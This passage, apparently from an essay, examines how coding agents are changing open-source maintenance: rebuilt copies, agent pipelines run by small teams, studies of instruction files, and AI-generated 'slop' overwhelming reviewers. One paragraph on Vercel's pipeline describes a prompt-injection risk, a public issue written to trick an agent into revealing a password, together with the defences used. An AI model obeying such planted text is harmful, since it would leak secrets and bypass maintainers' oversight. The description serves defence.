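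Cal.com, a scheduling service that presented itself as an open alternative to Calendly, closed its code. Pumfleet (2026) announced the decision on 14 April 2026 in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, giving "one simple reason: security". He argued that attackers can now use AI to scan public code for weaknesses. The company left a smaller open version, Cal.diy, which lacks team features, automated workflows and single sign-on for companies. FOSS Force, a news site about free software, doubted that hiding the code would work as well as the company hoped.

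Cal.com, which people sometimes cite as a victim of cheap copying, closed its code. This is weak evidence that its customers were ready to leave for a copy, because Pumfleet did not give copying as the reason. Closing the code does make copying harder, whatever the motive. Bleasel also thinks rebuilt copies most threaten businesses like Cal.com, which offer a cheaper, open version of a product people dislike, because a copy attracts the same customers with the same offer.

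Decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, announced on 15 October that it was closing and said AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot, in *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026), explains that decompilation suits agents because a computer can check the result against the original game. 404 Media, in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026), reported that hobbyists with AI could now do work that used to take teams of volunteers years. The closure is a problem for Bleasel's view that a copy can never reproduce a community, because a community can also fall apart without a competitor if the difficult work that brought its members together becomes easy.

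### Generated code in place of small libraries

Most programs rely on many small libraries, and each one can bring in someone else's bugs or a malicious update. If an agent can write the few functions that a program uses, its developers may not need the library. Lightspeed's *The Engine That Builds the Engine* (2026) gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who needed one piece of PyTorch, a large library for building neural networks. An agent studied the relevant code and reproduced that piece in 150 lines that ran faster than the original. The software consultancy Thoughtworks suggests in *The zero-cost fallacy* that teams ask whether they are importing 20,000 lines to solve a problem that needs 200.

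Small functions are probably the strongest case for interchangeability. A function that rounds dates has a clear specification and few hidden rules, so v is small, and the user doesn't have to persuade anyone else to switch. However, Thoughtworks notes that many of the success stories had detailed tests or specifications to work from. An agent can write a simple website generator in an hour, but in mid-2026 Thoughtworks considered cryptographic libraries and cross-browser interface frameworks too demanding. Models have improved quickly, so this may have changed since.

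Generated code also comes without maintainers. When someone finds a flaw in a shared library, its maintainers publish a fix that every user can install, whereas a team with its own version has to find and fix the flaw itself. OpenSearch, an open-source search project, also points out that regenerating larger, foundational software costs money in AI fees. Given the $1,100 spent on vinext, those fees seem minor for building something once, but they matter more if thousands of companies each pay to build, check and update the same thing.

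The libraries were free, so users save no money by leaving them, but the maintainers lose bug reports and recognition. Thoughtworks asks what will happen to people whose main reward was the credit.

### Do customers treat the copies as equivalent?

Lightspeed argues that coding agents make software a commodity. It says there used to be only a handful of good programs for any complex purpose, because each took so much skilled work. Agents can now produce any number of functionally similar ones, so no particular codebase is precious "as long as you're clear about what you want". Lightspeed thinks the value moves to the system that turns intentions into working code, and gives the example of the payments company Stripe, whose agents produce more than 1,000 merged pull requests a week.

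Lightspeed is a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain if people believe this. Its examples show companies writing their own software faster, but none shows customers abandoning a product for a rebuilt one. The condition of being clear about what you want is also hard to meet. Cloudflare's agents had clear requirements because the Next.js team had spent years writing them down.

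Bleasel's reply, that the value lay outside the code, is most convincing for hosting. Agents have made it much easier for people to run open-source programs on their own servers, yet AI tools create more than 60% of new databases at Supabase, which sells hosting for its own open-source software. Neon, another database company, has made the same argument. One of its employees spent about half a day and $100 rebuilding the web console that customers use to manage their databases, to show that the real product is the service behind it.

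Bleasel's evidence on trust is more mixed. He points to the vulnerabilities in vinext's first week, but by September Cloudflare had a version it called production-ready. A trusted original can evidently lose some of its advantage within months when its rival is a large company with security staff and an established reputation. An unknown developer who publishes a copy over a weekend would find it harder to earn users' trust.

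Large companies also keep paying for people whose code they could use for free. Anthropic bought Bun, a free tool for running JavaScript that had no revenue, and OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes free tools for Python. In *VoidZero is joining Cloudflare*, Evan You (2026) announced in June that the team behind Vite was joining the company and that Vite would stay open source. Cloudflare had already rebuilt Next.js on top of Vite for $1,100, and it still wanted the people who maintained Vite. These deals suggest that expertise remains scarce, as the small-team argument claims. They don't show that the software itself can be sold, since it was free before and after the deals.

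Thoughtworks raises a different objection to the commodity argument. It accepts that in economic theory the price of a library falls towards zero, because copying costs nothing, but argues that maintaining the library is expensive. That is a warning about the consequences if software is a commodity, not a reason to think it isn't one. One of Thoughtworks' anecdotes suggests that some buyers already treat libraries as replaceable. A company dropped an important dependency it could easily afford, because it did not want to set a precedent of paying open-source developers.

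Neither Lightspeed nor Thoughtworks gives the price or sales figures that would settle the disagreement. The most useful figures would be Vercel's hosting prices and customer numbers after September 2026, when vinext became a serious alternative. The two months since then are too short to judge by, since companies rarely move an important website so quickly and those that have moved have not yet been through a major update of Next.js. For small libraries, download counts are an unreliable substitute because automated systems download a library again each time they test a program that uses it. Agents run a lot of tests, so a library's downloads could rise while fewer people choose to use it.

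## How a few maintainers run a project with agents

Cloudflare paid for the Vite team to get its context, which the small-team argument assumes will stay scarce. Programmers were making similar claims long before coding agents existed.

### Why context might favour a small team

Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a "theory", an understanding of how the program solves the problem. The code and documentation record only part of this theory. The rest is in the programmers' heads and lets them judge, for instance, whether a new feature fits the way the program already works.

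Naur concluded that a program lives while a team that has its theory controls every change to it, and dies when that team breaks up, even if people keep running it. The death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive the program, a new team has to rebuild its theory.

This explains why people with context are valuable, but not why there should be few of them. Fred Brooks had supplied that reason in 1975 in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing large software projects. He pointed out that adding people to a project adds two kinds of work. Somebody has to train each newcomer in the technology, the goals and the plan, so training grows in proportion to the number of people. And if everyone's part has to fit everyone else's, each pair of people has to coordinate. A team of n people has

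n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Five people have 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and fifty people have 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. A team ten times as large therefore has more than 120 times as many channels to keep open.

Open-source projects avoid most of this coordination work because outside contributors rarely need to talk to one another. If five maintainers work with 45 outsiders, and each outsider deals with one maintainer, there are 10 channels among the maintainers and 45 to outsiders, or 55 in all. Five maintainers who each run nine agents also have 55. Replacing outsiders with agents therefore doesn't reduce coordination, and any reduction in work has to come from training. A maintainer may explain the project to an outsider who never returns, but can write the explanation once and load it into every agent's session, if a written explanation is enough.

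### From issue to merge

Vercel, the company behind Next.js, has published a detailed account of the agent pipeline it runs on its AI SDK. The SDK is a free toolkit for connecting applications to AI models, and developers download it over 20 million times a week. In *Building a software factory for AI SDK*, Grammel and Dodds (2026) report that by late June 2026 the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests, with more than 100 new issues arriving each month. They decided that maintainers could not catch up by working harder, and built what they call a software factory.

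The maintainers began with one agent that sorted issues into bugs, features and documentation. They added a separate agent for each new job because they expected a single agent with many skills to be harder to maintain and troubleshoot. A request from 24 July shows how the agents work together. A user wanted applications to be able to exclude certain websites when searching the web through OpenAI.

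1. A classifying agent labelled the issue as a feature request and gave its reasons in a comment.
2. An analysis agent wrote a short program to check that the feature was really missing. It then wrote a specification for an optional list of blocked sites and confirmed that adding one would not break existing applications.
3. An implementing agent wrote the code and opened a pull request. It also ran a real search with wikipedia.org blocked, to confirm that the search could not reach the site.
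4. A reviewing agent rated the risk of side effects as low and approved the change.
5. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, read the agents' evidence and the code, and merged the change.
6. The pipeline then copied the change into two older versions that Vercel still supports, a job called backporting. The change conflicted with the code of version 5, and an agent pushed a fix 17 minutes later. Grammel reviewed and merged both copies.

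Anyone can open an issue, so an attacker could write one that tricks an agent into revealing a password. Each agent therefore runs in an isolated environment with restricted network access and only the secrets its task needs. A person on the team approves every merge. The agents' evidence is meant to let that person check a documentation fix quickly and spend longer on a new function that other programs will rely on.

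After four weeks, agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests that the team merged each week. Grammel and Dodds also write that the pipeline accounts for 70–80% of closed issues. Open issues fell from 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August, a drop of 17%. At that pace, clearing the rest would take about another six months. The pipeline has made a bigger difference to backports, which the team used to skip because resolving the conflicts wasn't worth the effort. Agents now write more than half of the changes that go into version 6.

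These figures come from Vercel, which sells the hosting services that the pipeline runs on. Grammel and Dodds do not give the team's size, the cost, or the number of agent-written changes that the team later had to undo. They also do not say how many of the closed issues ended in a fix, what became of the almost 800 pull requests, or how many of the other 65–75% of merged changes came from outsiders rather than staff. If outsiders wrote many of those changes, Vercel has shown that agents help an open project keep up, but not that a few people can run it without outside code.

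Grammel prefers Vercel's own agents because he trusts them. In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) quotes him saying that when an agent with a specific prompt has a long record of fixing a certain kind of bug, "we develop trust in that particular agent configuration". That trust shortens his reviews, but a stranger's agent has no such record with him.

The web framework Astro has a similar pipeline, in which agents sort issues, reproduce bugs and propose fixes. It adds a step where the user who reported the bug tests the fix before any maintainer looks at it. Fred Schott, whose newer project Flue automatically closes outside pull requests, told MacManus that for five years Astro's issues had come in faster than the team could handle them, but that this had "totally shifted in the last six months". MacManus reports a large decrease in open issues but gives no numbers. Asking reporters to test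 fixes moves some of the checking from maintainers to users. That suits bugs, because the reporter can see whether the problem is gone, but the reporter is unlikely to notice if the fix breaks something else.

### Volunteers with agents

Unlike Vercel, Ben Balter had no paid engineers or servers of his own when he returned to a WordPress plugin for managing documents. He wrote it as a student in 2011, and it now runs on more than 2,000 sites, including the UK Ministry of Justice's intranet. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) says he had nearly stopped working on it by 2023, and that it once went 14 months without a release. He made seven commits in 2023 and four in 2024. In 2026, up to 7 November, the project had 756 commits, against a previous record of 467. Agents working for Balter made 478 of them, his co-maintainer Neil James made 138, and everyone else, including automated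 accounts, made 140.

Balter says nobody started paying him and he found no extra free time. His explanation is that projects die when "catching up costs more than ignoring them", and that agents made catching up easy. He reads every diff, the record of lines added and removed, and says review now takes minutes instead of evenings. He failed four times before he learned how to work with an agent. He says moving fast made the plugin safer, "mostly".

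Balter's case shows that one volunteer can return to a neglected project and revive it, though commit counts are a poor measure of how much the plugin improved. He still had a living project to return to because of James, a stranger who reported a bug in 2017 and stayed. James made most of the commits in every year but one from 2019 to 2024 and, in Naur's terms, preserved the theory of the program while Balter was away. An agent might have written many of the same commits, but the plugin would not have gained a second person who understood it.

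In his spare time, Julien Déramond maintains about ten repositories, including Bootstrap, a widely used toolkit for designing web pages. *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents* (Déramond, 2026) describes a Claude session called the conductor, which plans the work and never writes code. The conductor gives each task to a background agent on one of four Claude models, from a small one for scouting to the most capable one for architecture questions. Every agent follows a protocol of about 460 lines, which covers where it may work, what it may post on GitHub and how to ask a question. A small database stores the tasks, so a new session can carry on if the old one ends.

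Déramond designed all this around his own limits as a reviewer, writing that "my attention is the scarce resource". In an earlier job, Claude had opened about 80 pull requests in eight days, and his reviewing was the slowest step. He now caps how much can wait for him in each repository, and the conductor brings him one decision at a time, with enough explanation that he can answer without opening anything else. For Bootstrap, the agents have analysed every open item and prepared fixes in a repository he shares with Mark Otto, Bootstrap's co-creator. The agents post nothing without a maintainer. Déramond published his account on 7 October, four days after he started using the system, so it covers the design more than the results.

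### More changes, more reviewing

Jorge Castro warns people who copy this approach that they will have more to do. He co-founded Universal Blue, a community that makes several Linux desktop systems, and uses agents to maintain one of them, Bluefin. *You will be busier by a lot* (Biberovic, 2026) reports Castro's estimate that what once took him six months now takes six hours. But he has 300 reviews pending every day, and the project merges about 1,600 pull requests a month. Five agents and two people review each pull request before it reaches him. Even five minutes of human attention per change would take more than four hours a day.

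Balter and Castro describe opposite effects, probably because they used the saved time differently. Balter had agents work through years of neglected chores on a mature plugin, while Castro expanded what Bluefin takes on. He can now have an agent search the project's entire chat server for bugs that users never formally reported, and he does the same with angry Reddit threads. METR's hypothetical engineer likewise took on more code once code became quicker to write.

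Castro created a triage role instead of shrinking the team. People in this role may label issues but not accept code, and he says it has given people who used to idle something to do. Agents increased his need for people, though more to sort and review changes than to write them. That supports the small-team argument about who should write code but counts against its claim about how many people a project needs. Money has been less of a limit because all of Universal Blue costs about $60 a month to run, though other people donate much of the AI usage.

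Castro also says that a project without a working review process will fail if it tries this, and that a project can follow all his advice "and still fail". Accounts like these probably underrepresent failures, because people whose pipelines worked have more reason to write about them.

### Whether instruction files carry context

Many projects keep an instruction file for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which usually covers how to build and test the program and which conventions to follow. This is a problem for the argument that projects will shrink to small expert teams, because the file is in the public repository, and strangers' agents also get any context a maintainer puts there. Maintainers have to give their own agents any context the file leaves out, through instructions and review.

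The first careful test of files like AGENTS.md found that they make little difference to whether an agent succeeds. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with no file, with an AI-generated file, and with the developers' own file. Generated files lowered the success rate by 2% on average and developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Neither change was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Agents followed the instructions in the files, which led them to explore and test more and raised costs by about 20%. Overviews of the repository did not help, but the researchers recommend using the files to state unusual conventions.

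Newer agents gave a similar result. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Codex passed 59% of its runs without a file and 57% with one, while Claude Code passed 53% without and 56% with. The test was too small to be conclusive, as it would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Khatri traced the failures in runs that nearly passed to poor engineering, not missing facts. In one, the agent retried requests after a login had expired instead of renewing the login beforehand. A file did seem to save time in one project, where it included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though on only five tasks.

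In both tests, someone with context had already decided what to change, so neither test measured the kind of context that Ruiz and Naur had in mind. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents detailed specifications written by a model that could see the finished change. Khatri used the descriptions of pull requests that the projects had already merged. Naur doubted that anyone could write down the judgment behind such decisions. In *Programming as Theory Building*, he compared the similarities that programmers rely on to those between faces or tunes, and wrote that they "are not, and cannot be, expressed in terms of criteria".

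The experience of AutoGPT, an open-source project for building AI agents, fits his view. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the AutoGPT engineer Nicholas Tindle recalls that better documentation had no effect because outside contributors' agents didn't read it. The project then put instructions in the directories where agents were working. Its pull request template now leads agents to run the program and test their own changes, and automated checks block changes with too few tests. AutoGPT now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, but it does get working ones that don't fit its plans.

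The files thus gave strangers' agents the project's rules but not its priorities. Tindle considers a bad file worse than none, because AutoGPT's early ones drew agents' attention to irrelevant material. Still, he sees contributions from strangers' agents that follow the rules as "somebody else paying for your compute", whereas Ruiz concludes that projects should turn outside code away.

Agents can also help outsiders contribute to projects whose code they don't know. *vibecode your github issues* describes how its author, who knew Python but not the code of a tool called vdirsyncer, pointed an agent at it and got four pull requests merged. The post also mentions a change that the maintainer had to rework a good deal. This is one enthusiast's account, but de Icaza, who receives such fixes as a maintainer, has noticed a similar improvement. Maintainers' advantage in writing code that fits a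 project is therefore shrinking, while their advantage in deciding what belongs in it has so far held up better.

### How much results differ between projects

If agents did well only where someone with context guided them, their results should vary more from project to project than people's results do. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found this pattern. Russo compared 10,623 agent pull requests with 36,102 human ones, all opened in the same 280 public repositories between late December 2024 and July 2025. The main measure was how long each pull request took to be merged or closed.

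The time taken to settle pull requests varied more from project to project when agents wrote them. After allowing for the size of each change and for features such as the project's popularity, the variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). In a project one standard deviation slower than average, an agent's pull request typically waited about 2.8 times as long as usual, and a person's about 2.2 times as long.

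However, waiting time is a poor guide to code quality. Projects merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes and with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. If some projects merge agents' changes unread while others queue them for careful review, the same pattern would appear even if context made no difference.

Two of Russo's checks bear more directly on context. Just over half of the repositories had an instruction file for agents, but this explained almost none of the differences between projects. Owners and members of a project would normally have more context than strangers, but whether one of them had launched the agent explained only about a tenth of the differences in how often projects rejected agents' changes and almost none of the differences in waiting time. Russo could not identify who had launched one in five of the agents. Russo found no cause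 for the remaining variation, so the ratio is compatible with the claim about context but hardly supports it. The data also predate the agents that Balter and Vercel used in 2026.

### Whether maintainers keep their understanding

Naur thought programmers acquire a program's theory by building the program. If agents do the building, maintainers may gradually lose the context that is supposed to give them their advantage.

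One experiment gives some reason for concern that programmers learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, and the other group 67%. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01) and was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they review an agent's work. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but this difference was not statistically significant.

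How people used the assistant seemed to matter. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the four people who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it about that code averaged 86%. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may simply have been more curious.

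Using AI also weakens memory for code. In an experiment described in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

Other evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses the Trio result alongside a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. In that trial, access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain went to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

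The participants in these experiments were all learning something new, mostly with a chat assistant. Balter and Grammel already knew their projects, and their agents work alone for long stretches, so the experiments do not measure how quickly a maintainer's knowledge goes out of date. They do suggest that what a maintainer does after the agent finishes matters. Balter reads every diff, much as the two highest scorers studied code they had not written. Grammel reads the code together with evidence that agents have gathered, and checks riskier changes more closely. A maintainer with 300 pending reviews has much less time for each change, and the less of the new code maintainers read, the more out of date their knowledge becomes.

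Agents may also make lost understanding easier to recover, since a returning maintainer can ask one to explain unfamiliar code. But the maintainer has to notice the loss first. Naur tied the death of a program to the breakup of its team, and a program could die in a similar way if its team stays together but stops reading the code. The maintainers could keep merging agents' changes every day and discover the problem only when someone requests a change that none of them understands well enough to judge.

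## Why reviewing outside code has become the bottleneck

To keep understanding a program, maintainers have to read the changes that go into it. Coding agents have made that harder, because one person can now produce changes much faster than another can read them. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine (software that answers database queries). In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026), he describes an account that opened 12 pull requests there in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some had opened over 500.

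An agent can write such a change in a few minutes from a short prompt, but reviewing it still takes the time of someone who knows the system. Lamb often sees AI-written code that works but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has. Automated tests rarely catch this, because the code does what its tests check. Lamb notes that people make the same mistakes without AI, so the main change is the number of such submissions.

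Review also used to teach newcomers. But Lamb now often receives what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he doubts that either side learns anything from them. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor on a mailing list for open-source mentors who says reviewing now feels like doing "free work for robots".

### Why delays grow so fast near capacity

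Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains how a modest rise in submissions can overwhelm a project. Suppose a reviewer can handle μ changes a week on average and λ changes arrive. In the simplest model, changes arrive at random times, the reviewer takes them in order, and the time each review needs varies randomly (following an exponential distribution). The average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is then

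T = 1 / (μ − λ) weeks

For a reviewer who can handle 10 changes a week, this gives:

| Changes arriving per week | Average time until the review ends | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

Going from 8 changes a week to 9.5 adds 19% more work but quadruples the delay, because the reviewer has hardly any spare time left to catch up after a busy week. If 11 arrive each week, the formula no longer applies, and the queue grows by about one change a week.

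Maintainers can reject bad submissions without a full review, but this is quick only if they recognise them quickly. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week and a proper review takes an hour. Reviewing eight good changes takes eight hours, and rejecting twelve bad ones at five minutes each takes another, which leaves one hour to spare. If each rejection takes ten minutes, the volunteer has no time left. Developers call low-value AI-generated submissions that the sender has barely checked "AI slop", and they burden a project most when they look plausible.

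### How DataFusion handled its backlog

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. Some open pull requests are waiting for their authors, so the total overstates what maintainers had to review, but Lamb says he could no longer keep up.

He had always put newcomers first, because the project needed people to write code and teaching them was an investment. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), posted on 19 October, explains why he stopped. New contributors took up so much of his time that long-standing ones often waited weeks for a review, and larger work on making queries faster went more slowly than he wanted. He also blames his own habit of starting too many things at once. He now gives priority to people who use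 the software, previous contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts over a year old with a reasonable history.

In the queue example, suppose 11 changes arrive each week, 5 of them from regular contributors, and the reviewer always handles those first, even if it means interrupting another review. The regulars' changes then take 0.2 weeks on average, as if nobody else were in the queue. The reviewer has time for only five of the other six, so the newcomers' queue grows by one a week. This order protects the people a project already relies on, but it doesn't reduce the work, and newcomers bear all of the delay. Lamb admits that this makes it hard for newcomers to build a record, though he is confident that motivated ones will find a way.

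DataFusion also changed its rules:

- People without the right to merge changes may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts. GitHub now offers a similar limit as a setting.
- The project's AI policy asks agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those without it sooner.
- A script identifies accounts that open many pull requests, probably with little effort. Maintainers close these pull requests much more readily if the author ignores comments or pastes in an agent's replies.
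- Automated tests of outsiders' changes run on the outsiders' own GitHub allowance instead of the project's.

Moving the tests cut the wait for them to start from more than seven hours on some autumn days to minutes. But Lamb wrote on 1 December that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and that he did not expect this to change. The limit of three per person doesn't restrict the number of contributors, so a hundred newcomers can still have 300 pull requests open. The backlog might have grown faster without the limit, but nobody can tell from one project's history. Lamb does think the limit makes contributors choose which changes matter most and explain why, which helps him decide where to spend his time.

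He has also become stricter about the changes he does review. One contributor's code came with long, confusing comments, and Lamb asked for an explanation in the contributor's own words. After a few rounds of review, the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another change went from more than 1,200 lines to 191, and its effect became much clearer. In a third case, several people sent separate patches for particular kinds of query, and each patch caused new wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began work on a general design. All of this improved the code, but it took repeated attention from knowledgeable reviewers, which DataFusion is short of.

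Lamb agrees with Ruiz and Easton that code now takes almost no effort to write and that people who understand a system are scarce, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He plans to spend most of his time helping DataFusion's users understand it better and become contributors. In the queue example, this would help if some of them learned to review. With 11 changes arriving each week, a second reviewer who could handle only two would raise weekly capacity from 10 to 12. The queue would no longer grow endlessly, and the average delay would be one week if the two are treated as one faster reviewer. But training that person takes time from people who already understand the system, and the benefit comes later.

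### How widespread the problem is

DataFusion is one popular project whose maintainer writes about his difficulties. Afroz and colleagues looked for the same pressure across 294 widely used GitHub projects, all listed in a directory that points newcomers to projects with easy first tasks. They collected 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025, excluding those from accounts marked as bots. They fitted a statistical model to each measure's 2023 and 2024 data and used it to project 2025. They treat the gap between the projection and the actual 2025 results as the effect of AI.

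| Who opened the pull requests | Number, compared with the projection | Share merged, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| People who contributed more than once | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| People who contributed only once | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The 18% fall is relative. It implies that projects merged about two in five pull requests from one-time contributors, compared with about half if the trend had continued.

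A 6.8% rise was probably harmless for many projects. In the queue example, a reviewer who receives 8 changes a week would receive 8.5, and the average delay would grow from 0.5 weeks to 0.7. But a reviewer who was already receiving 9.5 would now get 10.1, more than they could handle. The 6.8% is also an average across projects that differ widely. Pull requests to Kibana, a data-display tool made by Elastic, rose 50%, from 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

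One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week across the 294 projects. The rest came from people who had contributed more than once, including core developers and company staff, but also strangers who sent several bad changes. If insiders with agents account for most of the growth, refusing outside code would have removed little of the extra reviewing in 2025. That would weaken the argument for small teams, which assumes that excluding strangers reduces reviewing.

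The study had no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI, so its estimates of AI's effect include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. The researchers tested their method by pretending that the change had come in January 2024, and found a false effect for issues but not for pull requests, so their results on issues are unreliable. The overall fall in the merged share should also lie between the falls for the two groups, but it is smaller than both, perhaps because the researchers made each projection separately. I trust the direction of these results more than the exact percentages.

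The study also ends in December 2025, and there are signs that slop grew much faster afterwards. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in the title or with a label. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786, the earliest from July 2024. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May 2026, then stayed about the same until the data ended in July.

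These 1,786 came from only 76 of the 10,000 projects. Hugging Face's Transformers library for AI models had 454 and Click, a Python library for command-line programs, had 291, together about 42% of the total. Half of the affected projects had fewer than five. Raskin and colleagues conclude that the problem may be less severe across open source than it seems to the maintainers who face it, though they think those maintainers have good reason to feel overwhelmed.

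The count is a lower bound, because the search could find only slop that someone had marked with particular words. It would have missed bad pull requests that maintainers closed without a label, and those under DataFusion's label for suspicious accounts, "Prolific Author". Maintainers and contributors also delete some pull requests, and seven disappeared after the researchers collected them but before they read them. On the other hand, maintainers may have mistaken some beginners' honest work for slop. Part of the rise could also come from the word "slop" becoming popular, if maintainers began to label pull requests they would previously have closed without comment.

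Most flagged pull requests looked ordinary. The typical one changed 37 lines in two files, and two-thirds linked to an issue. Only 14% disclosed AI use at the start. Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 and closed the rest in a median of about six hours, so maintainers seem to deal with most slop quickly once they get to it. Some of the reasons they gave were easy to check, such as 42 pull requests that did not build. Others depended on knowing the project, such as the 122 cases where the changes made no sense to the maintainer and the 92 where the maintainer saw no value in them. An automated filter can catch the first kind much more easily than the second.

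#### What maintainers report

Maintainers' estimates are much higher than the label counts. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, released on 20 October 2026, reports that 59% of maintainers had seen contributions grow since generative AI arrived. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop. In projects with more than 50 contributors, 69% of maintainers had seen growth, and the estimated share of slop was 31%.

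Large projects also seem to suffer more from the consequences. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 64% of their maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Their most common worry was burnout (63%), followed by the quality of contributions (60%). In smaller projects, code quality was still the top worry, according to Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). Large projects have more people to share the reviewing, but they are also more visible, so people who want to improve their profiles have more reason to contribute to them.

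The sample was small and probably not typical. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, points out that the 234 respondents came through the channels of the Linux Foundation and partners, including the software company Red Hat, which sponsored the survey. The slop figure averages the guesses of 111 people. Maintainers with a slop problem had more reason to answer.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. The 294 projects in Afroz and colleagues' sample received about 7,800 pull requests a week. A quarter of that would be nearly 2,000 slop pull requests a week, more than Raskin and colleagues found in two years across 10,000 projects. And if a quarter of pull requests had become worthless during 2025, the merged share would have fallen by much more than 1%. Some of the difference must come from unlabelled slop and from growth in 2026, but the survey's respondents may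 also have overestimated or work on projects that get more slop than most.

### Whether AI can do the reviewing

If agents produce the extra changes, they might also help to check them. According to Zorz, three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey use AI to vet incoming code, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Respondents who use AI estimated that it cut their reviewing time by more than 40%. In the queue example, a reviewer who needs 40% less time per change can handle almost 17 a week instead of 10. Even if 11 changes arrived each week, each would then take little more than a day on average, including the wait.

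This doesn't fit well with the same survey's finding that reviews are taking longer in large projects. Zorz notes that the savings shrink on harder work, and reviewing a stranger's change to a complex system is hard. METR's first trial also showed that people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

Xu and colleagues' study of GitHub's AI reviewer uses records of maintainers' activity in 3,937 Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026. It compares 689 maintainers who adopted the tool with others who had not yet done so, including 1,902 who never did. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and left 14% more comments on each. The researchers report this as a heavier workload, though maintainers could have reviewed more partly because the tool helped them.

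At any given moment, maintainers were 4.2% more likely to merge an open pull request from a person if the AI had reviewed it, but 21.5% less likely to merge a reviewed one from a bot. Both figures are relative to all pull requests without an AI review, from people and bots alike, so bots' changes might have merged more slowly anyway. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they opened 1.7% of the pull requests, so the study provides little evidence of how well an AI reviewer handles coding agents' work. People may also have submitted agents' code under their own names, which the researchers could not see.

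Suppose an AI reviewer raises capacity in the queue example by 10%, from 10 changes a week to 11. With 9.5 changes arriving each week, the average delay would fall from two weeks to about five days. But if the prospect of quick feedback also attracted 10% more changes, the delay would fall only to 1.8 weeks. That may be roughly what happened at first in the projects Xu and colleagues studied, where submissions from people jumped in the month after adoption. Submissions from people later fell below the comparison group's level, while submissions from bots kept rising.

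People's pull requests also had about 14% fewer added lines after adoption. That may explain some of the faster merging, since small changes are easier to check. The AI reviewer's advantage shrank as changes got larger, so it helped least with the changes that take people longest to review.

Lamb also says that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests apparently because a coding agent approved them, and that this has lowered the quality of the code. He now tries to review approved changes before they are merged, and asks for revisions or explanations where necessary. In that case, AI reviewing has added a step for the most knowledgeable person. An AI reviewer can reliably save that person time by filtering out plainly broken changes. It could save much more if its approval were reliable, but Lamb doesn't think it is yet.

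Other maintainers seem similarly cautious. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73% said they would be likely to adopt stricter automated tests, and 48% to use AI reviewers as a first filter.

### Proofs that a computer can check

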